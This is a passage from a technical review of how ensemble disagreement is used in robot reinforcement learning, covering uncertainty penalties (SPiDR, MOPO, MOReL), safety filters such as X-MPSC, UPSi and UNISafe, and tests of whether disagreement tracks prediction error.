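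The third step uses the real system, so the claim that the method is safe without real data holds only if the first guess for $\lambda$ is large enough. As et al. suggest basing that guess on prior knowledge, such as how faithful the simulator is, but the rule in step 2 does not use this knowledge. If $v$ averages 0.02, the rule gives a $\lambda$ of about 50 whether the simulator is wrong by a millimetre or by ten centimetres.

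The rule tends to give high values. A penalty of 1 at every step adds up to 100 when $\gamma=0.99$. To meet a budget of 10, a policy would have to keep to states and actions where disagreement is a tenth of the average or less, even if it never caused an unsafe event. This makes a safe first run more likely, but it also raises the chance that no policy meets the budget. The final step carries a different risk because it deliberately moves the real cost up towards the limit and relies on five or ten trials to judge the result.

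### Two older penalties for learned models

Before SPiDR, most work of this kind used learned ensembles and a fixed dataset. In MOPO, Yu and colleagues train several networks on the recorded transitions and run the policy for short stretches inside them. They then train the policy on a reduced reward,

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda u(s,a),$$

where $\hat r$ is the average reward that the networks predict and $u$ is the largest noise that any of them predicts. They chose the largest value instead of the mean in order to be conservative. The policy can still go where the data are thin, provided that the extra reward is worth the deduction.

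Kidambi and colleagues' MOReL uses a stricter rule. It treats a state-action pair as unknown if the largest distance between any two networks' predictions exceeds a threshold, and as known otherwise. Known pairs keep their ordinary reward and predicted next state. From an unknown pair, the simulated robot moves to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where the reward is $-\kappa$ at every step. With $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted return from HALT is about $-100\kappa$. A policy trained in this modified model learns to avoid unknown pairs almost completely if $\kappa$ is large. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes MOReL as the canonical method of constraining a policy through its model.

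Both designs are still in use. *MOBODY* (2025) trains a policy for one system with data from that system and from another with different dynamics. It computes the standard deviation of seven networks' predictions in each state dimension and subtracts a multiple of the largest from the reward. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a rollout in an absorbing state like MOReL's, but with a reward of 0 instead of a negative reward. This deters a policy only if it could have expected positive rewards by continuing. If the rewards were mostly negative, the policy would benefit from ending the rollout early.

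### A walking robot trained inside a learned model

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025), the revised version of *Offline Robotic World Model*, applied MOPO's idea to real legged robots. Its model, RWM-U, replaces the physics simulator during policy training. RWM-U uses the last 32 steps (0.64 seconds) of observations and actions to predict the next observation and which parts of the legs are touching something. It is trained to predict eight steps in a row from its own outputs so that it learns to cope with its earlier mistakes.

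The policy then trains on 4,096 parallel rollouts predicted by the learned model. Each rollout starts from a recorded observation and runs for 100 steps, or two seconds, before PPO updates the policy. After 2,500 such rounds, the policy has trained on about a billion steps, equivalent to 237 days of continuous walking. In these experiments, the model was trained on six million recorded steps, or about 33 hours. At each predicted step, the program subtracts $\lambda$ times the disagreement among the model's five output networks from the reward. This penalty matters more than in MOPO because the longer rollouts give the policy more time to reach situations where the model is wrong and learn to exploit its errors.

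Li and colleagues compared weights of 0.2, 1.0 and 2.0. With too small a weight, the policy earned high rewards in imagination, but on hardware the robot walked unsteadily, collided with things or stopped walking properly, according to the project page from ETH Zurich. With too large a weight, it often stood still or made small, useless movements. The weight of 1.0 gave stable walking. Designers can't use imagined reward to choose the best weight, because it is highest when the policy exploits the model's errors. As with SPiDR, they need a test on the real dynamics or a good substitute for them.

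The clearest evidence for the penalty comes from a comparison in simulation. Li and colleagues trained policies for a robot arm, a humanoid and the ANYmal quadruped, using four kinds of dataset for each, ranging from random movements to expert ones. One baseline, MBPO-PPO, used the same basic world model and learning algorithm but no ensemble or penalty. It was often adequate on the arm, because a good dataset covers most of what an arm does, but it led to falls and collisions on the walking robots, where the penalized version did much better.

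For the real robots, an ANYmal D and a Unitree G1 humanoid, Li and colleagues trained the policies entirely from existing data. The real-world part of that data came from about an hour of walking. The robot chose random velocity commands, predicted where each would take it, and rejected any that would lead out of a marked area. This produced about 200,000 transitions and no falls. Because the model is trained on data without falls, the penalty has to keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

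The first version of the paper stated that this approach trained a locomotion policy "without any reliance on a physics simulator". The policy did practice without a simulator, but some of the data came from one. According to an appendix, training on real data alone was not fully stable, partly because the real recordings lacked the contact labels needed to calculate rewards accurately. In the revised version, the best result, a score of 0.91, came from a model trained on 800,000 simulated and 200,000 real transitions, so a simulator still supplied most of the experience and the hour of real walking corrected it. The best policies trained on mixed data outperformed policies trained directly in a simulator by standard methods.

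Li and colleagues also plotted the ensemble's disagreement beside its prediction error and found that the two rose together. Singh later examined this result independently. The weight of 1.0 applies to a standard deviation in the released code, while SPiDR's weight of 45 applies to a variance, so the two weights are not comparable.

### Five models of an artificial muscle

A learned ensemble can also replace just one part of a simulator. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a survey, cites early work on quadrupeds in which randomizing the dynamics was not enough. The engineers first had to improve the motor model and then randomize only what remained uncertain. The problem is worse for robots with artificial muscles, whose response to a command depends on their recent history, temperature and friction along the tendons.

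In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks*, Schneider, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used PAMY2, a four-jointed robot arm with air-filled muscles that pull on tendons. They recorded 2,500 random two-second movements, about 1.4 hours of data, and trained five networks to predict the torque at each joint from recent positions and commands. Because the arm has no torque sensors, they fed the predicted torques to a physics simulator and compared the resulting joint positions with the recorded ones. A conventional muscle model with 37 fitted parameters was much less accurate than the networks, which suggests that the model's equations were wrong and that randomizing their parameters would not have corrected them.

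At every simulation step during policy training, the program picks one of the ensemble's five networks at random to supply the torques. It also subtracts a penalty from the reward, proportional to the standard deviation of the five predicted torques, summed over the joints. The networks differ only in their initial weights and the order of their training data.

Sampling a new network at each step is a mild form of randomization, because a step lasts only two milliseconds. If one network overestimates a torque and another underestimates it, their errors largely cancel. Over a second, or 500 steps, the average of such independent errors is about 22 times smaller than a single error. The policy therefore trains on a slightly noisy average of the five networks rather than on five consistently different arms. Keeping the same network for a whole episode would expose the policy to lasting errors,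 which a real arm is more likely to have.

The policies transferred to the real arm on three tasks: reaching a target, swinging a ball on a string into a cup, and returning table-tennis balls. Schneider and colleagues ran 100 trials per task, then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Without the disagreement penalty, or with one network instead of five, the policies got worse at table tennis, but results on the other two tasks were mixed. They attribute the mixed results to the large dataset, which left little uncertainty. When they reduced the dataset for the reaching task below 1,000 movements (33 minutes), success fell with either five networks or one, but it fell further with one.

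Reducing the weight from 1,250 to 250 on a plain penalty for rapid changes in the command lowered performance on all three tasks. The recorded movements were fairly smooth, so a jerky policy took the networks outside their training data. In this case the smoothness penalty helped keep the policy close to that data, which is what disagreement is supposed to do, and it did so more reliably.

### A price, a limit, a stop or a sample

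These methods all discourage the policy from depending on uncertain predictions, but they treat the same situation differently. Suppose a shortcut yields 5 more reward than a longer route, causes no unsafe event in the model, and passes through one state where the weighted disagreement is 2.

With a reward penalty, the shortcut is still worth 3 more than the long route, so the policy takes it. If training instead limits average disagreement to 1 per run, the policy can take the shortcut in at most half of its runs, even if the reward is raised to 500. MOReL's rule depends only on whether disagreement exceeds a threshold. If the shortcut's disagreement is just below the threshold, it carries no penalty, but if it is just above, the policy almost certainly takes the long route. A policy trained by sampling ensemble members is not penalized for disagreement itself, and takes the shortcut if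 it works well on average across the members.

| Approach | Example | What the designer sets | Result of too much caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalize cost | SPiDR | Weight and budget | No policy meets the budget |
| Penalize reward | MOPO, RWM-U | Weight | The robot stands still |
| Stop the rollout | MOReL | Threshold and final penalty | The policy keeps to recorded behaviour |
| Sample members | Muscle arm | Number and variety of members | The policy gives up performance for robustness |

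The first two approaches are more closely related than the example suggests. A primal-dual solver for SPiDR maximises the reward minus $m$ times the penalized cost, so each step contributes

$$r(s,a)-m\,c(s,a)-m\lambda\,v(s,a).$$

This is a reward penalty with weight $m\lambda$, where the solver adjusts $m$ until the policy just meets the budget. If the policy is well within the budget, $m$ falls to zero and disagreement is not penalized. The designer has to decide how many unsafe events a unit of disagreement counts as, rather than how much reward to subtract for it.

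Applying the penalty to the cost signal is the natural choice when the robot must respect a limit, since a penalty on the reward lets a policy take risks if better performance makes up for it. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which analyses variants of MOPO and MOReL, describes MOPO's method as a negative bonus and MOReL's as truncation. Truncation prevents the policy from gaining anything from long stretches of unreliable prediction, but a small change in the threshold can make a whole route available or unavailable.

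### When caution makes the policy worse

A penalty discourages uncertain actions whether they are dangerous or harmless. As and colleagues acknowledge that SPiDR may therefore avoid high-reward regions that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation. In their experiments, the lost reward was usually small, and on four of the six simulated tasks the policies came close to the best reward achievable under the test dynamics.

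Those experiments used fairly narrow parameter ranges. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) used much wider ones on the PointGoal2 task, and warns that SPiDR's penalty "can become overly conservative under large uncertainty sets and hinder learning". Using the variance makes this worse, because doubling every range without changing $\lambda$ makes the penalty about four times as strong. Retuning $\lambda$ can correct the penalty's overall size, but it can't fix a penalty that is high for actions the task requires.

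Too many models can make a policy overcautious even without a penalty. In *Modelling Generalized Forces with Reinforcement Learning for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Jeong, Kay and colleagues (2019) trained a Sawyer robot arm to push an object to a target without grasping it. They corrected a physics simulator with small learned forces on the arm and the object, so that simulated movements matched real ones. They trained each correction model on only five recorded trajectories, and trained policies with one, three or five of these models. Each policy then made 50 attempts on the real robot.

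| Training model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original simulator | 38% |
| Original simulator with a gradual increase in difficulty | 62% |
| The same, with random forces | 70% |
| One learned correction | 58% |
| Three learned corrections | 84% |
| Five learned corrections | 74% |

Jeong and colleagues think that a single model overfitted its five trajectories, while five models made the simulated task harder than the real one and the policy too conservative. The first explanation has reasonable support, since the policy succeeded 42 times with three models and 29 times with one, although the extra models also brought in more real data. The evidence for the second is the drop from 42 successes with three models to 37 with five, which could easily be due to chance. Training with random forces not fitted to the robot worked better than training with a single learned model, so variety during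 training mattered as well as accuracy.

The extra simulators in SPiDR only improve the estimate of disagreement. The policy never runs in them, so they do not make the task harder in this way. This is why As and colleagues could increase the number of simulators to 128 with little effect on reward.

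## How is disagreement used by a controller while the robot is running?

A disagreement penalty acts only during training, so once the policy is on the robot, nothing checks whether its next action leads somewhere the models disagree. A *safety filter* adds this check. It replaces any action the policy proposes if it can't show that the robot will stay safe. The filter works with any policy, including one trained without a penalty, and with a human operator.

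The filter needs a rule for turning the spread of predictions into an uncertainty set. Some designs widen the predicted states in proportion to the spread. Others treat every prediction whose spread exceeds a threshold as unsafe.

### Three standard deviations and a worst case

Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, widen the prediction. They consider *control-affine* systems, in which the state changes at the rate

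$$\dot s=f_1(s)+f_2(s)\,a.$$

Here $f_1$ is the motion without any command, and $f_2$ is the effect of each unit of command. The model is the average of five trained networks, each with one part for $f_1$ and one for $f_2$. For every entry of $f_1$ and $f_2$, the controller allows for an error of up to three standard deviations of the five predictions at that state. None of five predictions can be more than two standard deviations from their average, so the interval includes all five with a margin.

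Suppose the networks predict that each unit of braking slows a cart by 1.0 m/s² on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that full braking is five units. The interval for one unit is 0.7 to 1.3, so in the worst case full braking slows the cart by only 3.5 m/s². From a speed of 2 m/s, the cart then needs 0.57 m to stop, compared with 0.40 m under the average prediction. The filter must therefore brake earlier, and the extra distance depends on how much the networks disagree in that state.

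To find every state from which the robot can stay safe, Wang and colleagues use *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*. Let $\ell(s)$ be the distance to the nearest failure state, with a negative sign inside the failure region. The value $V(s)$ is the lowest $\ell$ on the robot's path when the controller tries to keep it high and the model error always takes its worst allowed value. The robot is safe if $V(s)>0$. The method calculates $V$ backwards in time and solves a small game at each state:

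$$\max_a\;\min_{e_1,e_2}\;\nabla V(s)\cdot\big[f_1(s)+e_1+\big(f_2(s)+e_2\big)a\big],$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are now the average predictions and $e_1$ and $e_2$ the errors within the intervals. This is hard in general because $e_2$ multiplies the command. Wang and colleagues derive an exact solution for the case where each error and each command has its own fixed range that includes zero. The best command for each motor is then its maximum, its minimum or zero. Zero is best when the networks disagree about the direction of the effect. If the standard deviation for the cart's brake were 0.4, the interval would run from −0.2 to 2.2, and braking might speed the cart up.

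By Lemma 1 of Wang and colleagues, every state in the computed safe set is safe on the real system if the errors in $f_1$ and $f_2$ lie inside the intervals at every state. This condition is close to the calibrated-model assumption of H-UCRL with $\beta$ fixed at 3. The lemma does not apply if even one state has an error of 14 standard deviations, as in the earlier one-step example. Wang and colleagues call the ensemble's spread a heuristic measure and acknowledge that the intervals may not match the real errors.

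### A pendulum and a wheeled robot

In Wang and colleagues' first test, a simulated pendulum had to stay within 108 degrees of upright for 0.7 seconds. With only 300 training samples, the computed safe set lay entirely inside the true one, which they could calculate from the pendulum's equations. The set computed from the average model alone included unsafe states. Lemma 1 predicts the first result, but that result doesn't show that the errors were inside the intervals everywhere, because a set can be safe even if some errors fall outside them.

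They also tried intervals of constant width, set using conformal prediction, which takes an error limit from held-out data. They used 5,000 calibration samples and a target of covering 95% of errors. The resulting safe set was empty, because a width large enough for the worst-modelled states was far too large elsewhere. A third baseline let the interval vary with the state but not with the command, so coasting and full braking were treated as equally uncertain. It found a smaller safe set than the full method. The full method also recovered more of the true set than either baseline at every training size tested. This is good evidence that the spread indicated where the pendulum model could be trusted, at least in a system with two state dimensions.

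The second test used a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, which carried a payload at constant speed inside a rectangular area. Its four-dimensional state consisted of two position coordinates, heading and turning speed. The team recorded 120 random drives of about five seconds each, or ten minutes in total. The robot left the area when it started from two states that the average model classed as safe, but stayed inside when it started from two nearby states that the full method classed as safe.

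Wang and colleagues then used the safe set as a filter. The robot drove straight ahead until it was about to leave the set, then the safety controller took over and turned as sharply as possible, which kept the robot inside the area. A second filter used a standard car model, which assumes that the robot reaches any commanded turning speed at once. It intervened later and let the robot leave. This assumption is similar to the missing motor delay in ANYmal's simulator. The test doesn't show how much the ensemble's spread contributed, because the two filters differed in both their model and their allowance for error, and the team reports only one run of each.

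The main limitation is the number of state dimensions. The usual method solves the game on a grid, which at 100 points per dimension needs 100 million points for four dimensions and $10^{24}$ for twelve. A *control barrier function* avoids a search over whole paths. It is a function of the state that is positive in the safe region, and the filter limits how fast it may fall at each step. For a control-affine model, this limit is a linear condition on the action. *CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and Jain, 2026) tightens the condition according to the uncertainty of a learned model, and *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) sets the margin with a version of conformal prediction that adapts over time. A suitable function is hard to find, and becomes harder to find as the number of dimensions grows.

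### Planning a way out at every step

A *predictive safety filter* doesn't compute the whole safe set. At each step it searches for one safe plan from the robot's current state:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter looks for a sequence of $N$ actions that keeps every predicted state safe and ends in a *terminal set*, a region where a simple backup controller is known to keep the robot safe indefinitely. Among all such sequences, it chooses the one whose first action is closest to the proposal.
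3. The robot carries out the first action, and the filter plans again from the new state.

If a safe plan can start with the proposed action, the controller takes that action unchanged. This is a form of *model predictive control*, which plans a few steps ahead, takes one step and replans.

Since the model may be wrong, the filter surrounds the predicted path with a *tube* that should contain every path the real robot might take. The tube widens like the error radius in Asadi and colleagues' bound. At each step, the existing deviation grows or shrinks by some factor, and the largest new deviation, $w$, is added. A feedback controller keeps the tube narrow by steering the robot back towards the planned path. If the controller halves the existing deviation at each step and $w$ is 1 cm, the tube's half-width never exceeds 2 cm. The filter accepts a plan only if the entire tube stays out of the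 unsafe region. These filters differ in how they get $w$ from an ensemble.

### One tube for each network

*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) presents X-MPSC, a method that gives each of five networks its own tube. Every network receives the same planned actions but predicts each step from its own previous prediction, and the noise it predicts sets the width of its tube. The filter accepts a plan only if all five tubes stay within the limits and end in the terminal set. When the networks disagree, their tubes drift apart and an acceptable plan is harder to find, so disagreement affects the filter even though it never calculates a variance across the networks.

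The safety argument assumes that the real robot stays inside the tubes, or at least in the space between them. When the safe region is convex, the space between safe tubes is safe too. In the earlier rollout example, the robot ended far outside the range of the five members' predictions, so the assumption would fail unless the tubes were much wider than the spread of those predictions. Gronauer and colleagues call the assumption "very strong" because the networks are accurate only where they have data. The terminal set helps because the robot must always be able to return to a familiar region within $N$ steps, so it can't go far from its data.

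In simulations of a pendulum, cart-pole, two-jointed arm and drone, X-MPSC broke the safety limits far less often while policies were still learning than five other safe-learning methods did, but earned a slightly lower reward than the best of them. The networks started with 8,000 samples from a cautious backup controller, which is less than three minutes of experience at 50 steps per second. Adding a rough physics model to each network reduced violations by roughly another factor of ten, even though the physics model's parameters were 20% off. On the pendulum, violations fell as the ensemble grew from one network to three and then five. Larger ensembles make the filter more conservative, since a single network that wrongly predicts danger can rule out a safe plan.

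### UPSi's certainty test

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, point out that X-MPSC has no explicit rule against planning through states where the networks are unreliable. A plan may look safe only because the model is wrong there, just as a policy can score well by exploiting a simulator's errors. Their filter, UPSi, keeps its plans inside a *certain set* of states and actions. A state and action belong to this set if

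$$\frac1m\operatorname{tr}\Big[\bar\Sigma\,\big(\bar\Sigma+\hat\Sigma\big)^{-1}\Big]$$

is at least a chosen threshold. Here $m$ is the number of state dimensions, $\bar\Sigma$ is the noise that the networks predict and $\hat\Sigma$ is the spread of their mean predictions. In one dimension, this is the predicted noise variance divided by the total variance. It is near 1 when the networks agree and near 0 when their disagreement is much larger than the noise.

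In the running example the ratio is 0.93, which passes a threshold of 0.9. The result depends as much on the predicted noise as on the disagreement. If each member predicted a standard deviation of 0.005 instead of 0.05, the same means would give a ratio of 0.11 and fail. Averaging over dimensions can also hide disagreement in one of them. Suppose a drone has twelve state dimensions, and the ratio is 0 for the roll angle and 1 for the other eleven. The average is 0.92, which passes the 0.9 threshold even though the networks disagree completely about the roll angle.

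Inside the certain set, UPSi does not use disagreement. It combines the networks into one prediction and builds a single tube around that prediction. At each step, the tube's width has three parts: the previous width carried forward by the dynamics, an allowance for predicted noise, and an allowance for the curvature of the dynamics, which the linear calculation leaves out. The whole tube must stay within both the safety limits and the certain set.

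Theorem 1 states that the tube contains every state the real system can reach. A second theorem states that if the filter finds a plan at the start, it will always find one, so the system never breaks its limits. Together they require several assumptions:

- A known controller keeps the robot within a safe region, and data from that controller make the ensemble certain there.
- Inside the certain set, the average prediction is exactly right, and the predicted noise is at least as large as the real noise.
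- Further training never makes the noise estimates worse or the certain set smaller.
- The real noise is bounded and the dynamics are smooth, with known constants.
- The backup controller keeps the tube from growing inside the terminal set, and the tube from each new plan fits inside the previous one.

The second assumption, that the networks are right whenever they agree well enough, is the crucial one. Frauenknecht and colleagues say that this typically holds if the networks have enough capacity, but it fails in the running example. A tube that covers 99% of the predicted noise extends 0.13 cm to either side of the predicted 1.00 cm, so the real movement of 1.20 cm is outside it, even though the state passed the certainty test. The smoothness assumption also excludes the abrupt contacts of a walking robot.

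To check Theorem 1, the team predicted a tube for a simulated cart-pole and compared it with 100,000 simulated runs, all of which stayed inside. They had trained the ensemble on 30,000 rollouts to make it highly accurate, and they supplied the true noise limit and smoothness constants. The result therefore supports the tube's geometry, but it doesn't show that the certainty test would detect an inaccurate model.

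### What UPSi achieved in practice

For their learning experiments, Frauenknecht and colleagues simplified the method, acknowledging that this breaks the guarantees. They used no feedback controller and required certainty only along the centre of the tube. They also added noise variances instead of widths, which is right for typical noise but not for the worst case. If deviations neither grow nor shrink, the tube is then three times as wide after nine steps as after one, instead of nine times. They also allowed the planner to exceed the limits at a high penalty.

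On three simulated tasks, with eight training runs for each, UPSi broke the safety limits less often than X-MPSC, particularly on the cart-pole and the drone. Policies trained with UPSi performed about as well as those trained without a filter. The table shows how often each filter failed to find a plan during training, what share of actions it changed during evaluation, and how long it took to plan one step during training.

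| Task (state dimensions) | Filter | No plan found | Actions changed | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2) | UPSi | 0.04% | 11–52% | 0.04–0.10 s |
| | X-MPSC | 0.56% | 0–50% | 0.25–0.96 s |
| Cart-pole (4) | UPSi | 0.75% | 46–96% | 0.27–1.7 s |
| | X-MPSC | 7.15% | 0–80% | 0.41–9.1 s |
| Drone (12) | UPSi | 0.42% | 81–100% | 10–26 s |
| | X-MPSC | 0.65% | 0–39% | 4.7–37 s |

Frauenknecht and colleagues think X-MPSC did worse because it lacks a certainty constraint. This is plausible because the difference was larger on tasks with more dimensions, where a planner has more opportunities to exploit the model. But the filters also used different solvers and tubes, and the team tuned UPSi's settings for these experiments while taking X-MPSC's from the earlier paper. UPSi's planner could also return a plan that slightly exceeded the limits, which may partly explain why it failed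 less often.

The tubes were narrower than the theory requires. For the drone, the team chose a width that covers 40% of the predicted noise in all twelve dimensions at once. This allows for 3.2 standard deviations per step in any single direction, which is the more relevant figure because the drone's safety limits concerned only roll and pitch. The pendulum's tube nominally covered 70% of the noise but allowed for only 1.6 standard deviations in each direction.

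Speed is the main obstacle to using UPSi on hardware. A controller that runs 50 times per second has 0.02 seconds per step, so planning for the drone was at least 500 times too slow. Even planning for the pendulum ran at no more than 25 steps per second. X-MPSC is also slow, because its computing time grows with the cube of both the horizon and the combined number of states, actions and constraints. Gronauer and colleagues therefore used no more than 20 neurons per hidden layer.

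### Filtering actions from camera images

A tube needs a short list of state variables, which a robot pulling blocks from a Jenga tower doesn't have. Such a robot can instead use a *latent world model*, which compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how it will change with the robot's actions. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained one on images of a simulated car that never entered a forbidden region. When they had the model predict a drive into that region, it wrongly predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A safety filter that relied on this prediction would let the car enter the forbidden region.

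Their remedy, UNISafe, classes unreliable predictions as failures. After training the world model, they train a separate ensemble of small networks to predict the next latent state, and measure disagreement with the Jensen–Rényi divergence. If $z$ is the latent state and $u$ the disagreement about the step that led to it, the safety margin is

$$\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\big\{\ell(z),\;b\,(\theta-u)\big\},$$

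where $\ell(z)$ is negative if a trained classifier recognises a failure, $\theta$ is the threshold and $b$ is a positive scaling factor. The margin is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if disagreement exceeds the threshold. They choose $\theta$ with conformal prediction on held-out recordings, so that the filter rarely rejects familiar situations.

A threshold alone would react only to the next step. UNISafe therefore also uses reachability analysis and calculates, leaving out discounting,

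$$V(z,u)=\min\big\{\tilde\ell(z,u),\;\max_a V(z',u')\big\},$$

where $z'$ and $u'$ follow from action $a$. $V$ is negative if every course of action eventually leads to a failure or an unreliable prediction. The latent state for the robot-arm tasks has 1,536 dimensions, far too many for a grid, so Seo and colleagues approximate $V$ with reinforcement learning inside the world model. This also produces a fallback policy. While the robot is running, the filter lets an action through if the next state's value is above a small margin, and otherwise uses the fallback policy.

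Seo and colleagues first tested this on a simulated car that had to avoid a circular obstacle, using training data with few examples of failure. Adding the disagreement threshold cut the share of unsafe states that the filter wrongly classed as safe from 30% to 5%. It also raised the share of safe drives from 63% to 82% across 181 difficult starting positions facing the obstacle. But over all safe starting positions, the two versions of the filter did about equally well, at 98% and 97%, so the threshold helped only where the known danger was close. The researchers also used the car's true position to switch off the penalty outside the mapped area, which they could not have done with images alone.

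The threshold has to be set carefully. In a version of the task where the training data contained no failures, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states, but raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced this to 43%.

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. Seo and colleagues ran 1,000 trials per filter and compared several uncertainty measures:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
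|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Also Jensen–Rényi divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Also variance of the members' means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Also largest predicted noise | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |

The divergence gave the best balance between success and failure, though the variance of the means had slightly fewer failures. The researchers trained the members used for that variance to predict only means, not noise. They argue that the variance therefore mixes noise with lack of knowledge and makes the filter too cautious. The measure based on predicted noise, which MOPO also uses, did worse than the divergence on both success and failure. Even with the divergence, the filter allowed a failure in one trial out of five.

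The hardware test used a Franka Research 3 arm with two cameras and a real Jenga tower. The training data were 720 recordings: 480 successful attempts, 90 collapses and 150 random movements without contact. A person controlled the arm remotely while the filter checked each command. It allowed the careful tilting and pulling that the game requires, but corrected erratic movements that might have toppled the tower. Seo and colleagues then replayed the commands from 50 attempts that had ended in a collapse. The tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the filter that accounted only for the recorded failures. This shows that disagreement helped to prevent real accidents. The replay test doesn't measure how often the filter interrupts good play, because all the replayed attempts had originally ended in a collapse.

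UNISafe does not guarantee overall safety, as Seo and colleagues acknowledge. The conformal threshold limits false alarms on familiar data but does not limit missed dangers. All ensemble members also work from the same compressed image, so they can agree on a wrong prediction if the compression leaves out something important or if the physics has changed but the scene looks the same.

### Choosing between the three

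The methods range from a few state dimensions with a conditional guarantee to more than a thousand without one.

| | Wang and colleagues | Frauenknecht and colleagues | Seo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of disagreement | Sets the width of the error intervals | Decides where the filter may plan | Marks predicted states as failures |
| Largest state tested | 4 dimensions | 12 dimensions | 1,536 latent dimensions |
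| Main computation | Before the robot runs | At every step, up to 26 s | Before the robot runs, then under 0.1 s per step for prediction and disagreement |
| Tested on hardware | Yes | No | Yes |

Each method is conservative for a different reason. Wang and colleagues allow for every error taking its worst value at every moment, although real errors rarely all do the most harm at once. X-MPSC has to plan for whichever network predicts the worst outcome. The two threshold methods are all-or-nothing, like MOReL, so how conservative they are depends mainly on where the designer sets the threshold. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes excessive conservatism as a common problem in methods that tighten safety limits according to model uncertainty. None of the teams tested all three approaches on the same task, so their results don't show which gives up the least performance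 for a given level of safety.

The methods also differ in what they do when no safe action exists. Outside the safe set, the controller of Wang and colleagues can still choose the action whose worst-case outcome is best, but without any assurance of safety. X-MPSC continues with its last successful plan, and if it finds no new plan for $N$ steps in a row, it relaxes the safety limits and penalizes violations. The planner rarely failed on most tasks, but in the worst case on the two-jointed arm, it failed at about 39% of steps.

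UPSi also continues with its last plan when it cannot find a new safe one. In theory, the backup controller should take over at the end of that plan. But the practical version enlarges the terminal set as the robot learns, and the backup controller may not work everywhere in the larger set. So if the filter still has no new safe plan when the old one runs out, after eight steps for the drone, it carries out the policy's action unchecked.

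If even the fallback action leads to disagreement above the threshold, UNISafe halts the arm until a human helps. In Seo and colleagues' Jenga tests, the arm kept working when the target block had an unfamiliar colour, but halted when the scene looked very different from the training images. Halting is a good last resort for this arm, but a drone in the air or a quadruped in mid-stride can't simply stop, so it needs a backup controller that still works when the model fails.

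## Does disagreement track the size of prediction error when it is measured?

Penalties, thresholds and safety filters rely on disagreement being higher where the model is more wrong. Some need only a correct *ranking*, so that of any two situations, the one with more disagreement has the larger error. Others need a correct *scale*, so that a given amount of disagreement corresponds to a known amount of error.

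Suppose a model's errors in four situations are 2, 4, 6 and 8 mm, and the standard deviations of the members' predictions are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 mm. The standard deviations rank the situations perfectly by error, but every error is ten times the standard deviation. If the standard deviation were instead 6 mm in all four situations, three of the errors would lie within it, which is about the right share, but it would not show which situation to avoid.

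Researchers usually measure ranking with *Spearman's rank correlation*, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and close to 0 if their orders are unrelated. They often measure scale with *one-sigma coverage*, the share of errors no larger than one standard deviation. This share is 68% for a Gaussian of the right width.

A threshold can work if disagreement only ranks the errors correctly. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) ends each rollout when disagreement exceeds a chosen quantile of its values on the training data. If every spread were ten times too small, the threshold would be too, and the rollouts would end at the same steps. The safety filter of Wang and colleagues also needs the right scale, because it allows for errors of up to three standard deviations. With a penalty, the weight $\lambda$ can make up for a spread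 that is too small by the same factor everywhere, but not for a factor that varies.

### Ranking errors when a policy exploits the model

Lu and colleagues compared several measures on HalfCheetah and Hopper, which are simulated running and hopping tasks. In one test, they trained each ensemble on recordings from one policy and checked its predictions on recordings from others. In another, they trained policies inside the model without a penalty and selected those whose returns the model overestimated most. They then loaded the states and actions from these policies' rollouts into the true simulator and compared the resulting next states with the model's predictions. A penalty should catch the errors found this way, because they come from policies that had learned to exploit the model.

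The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the squared one-step error.

| Measure | HalfCheetah, other recordings | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest pairwise distance | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted noise | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
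| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| KL divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The simpler measures clearly did better than those that compare whole distributions. MOPO's measure, the largest predicted noise, came close to the best even though it ignores differences between the members' means. This fits the earlier point that a network's predicted noise can absorb systematic errors. On HalfCheetah, every measure ranked errors less well once a policy exploited the model, and Lu and colleagues concluded that penalties need further work to handle this case.

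The measures were also tested on whether they could pick out the largest errors in a rollout. A step chosen at random from the worst 1% had a higher total standard deviation than a randomly chosen step from the rest 93% of the time. But because the worst steps are rare, there were still many false alarms. Averaged over thresholds, only about a quarter of the flagged steps were among the worst 1%.

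The measures were worse at detecting how far a state and action lay from the training data. Lu and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a model may be accurate where it has no data, and a policy can then learn from its predictions there. But they also mention a less welcome explanation, that a network may map very different inputs to similar internal values and so treat an unfamiliar situation as familiar.

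### Twenty trajectories of a walking robot

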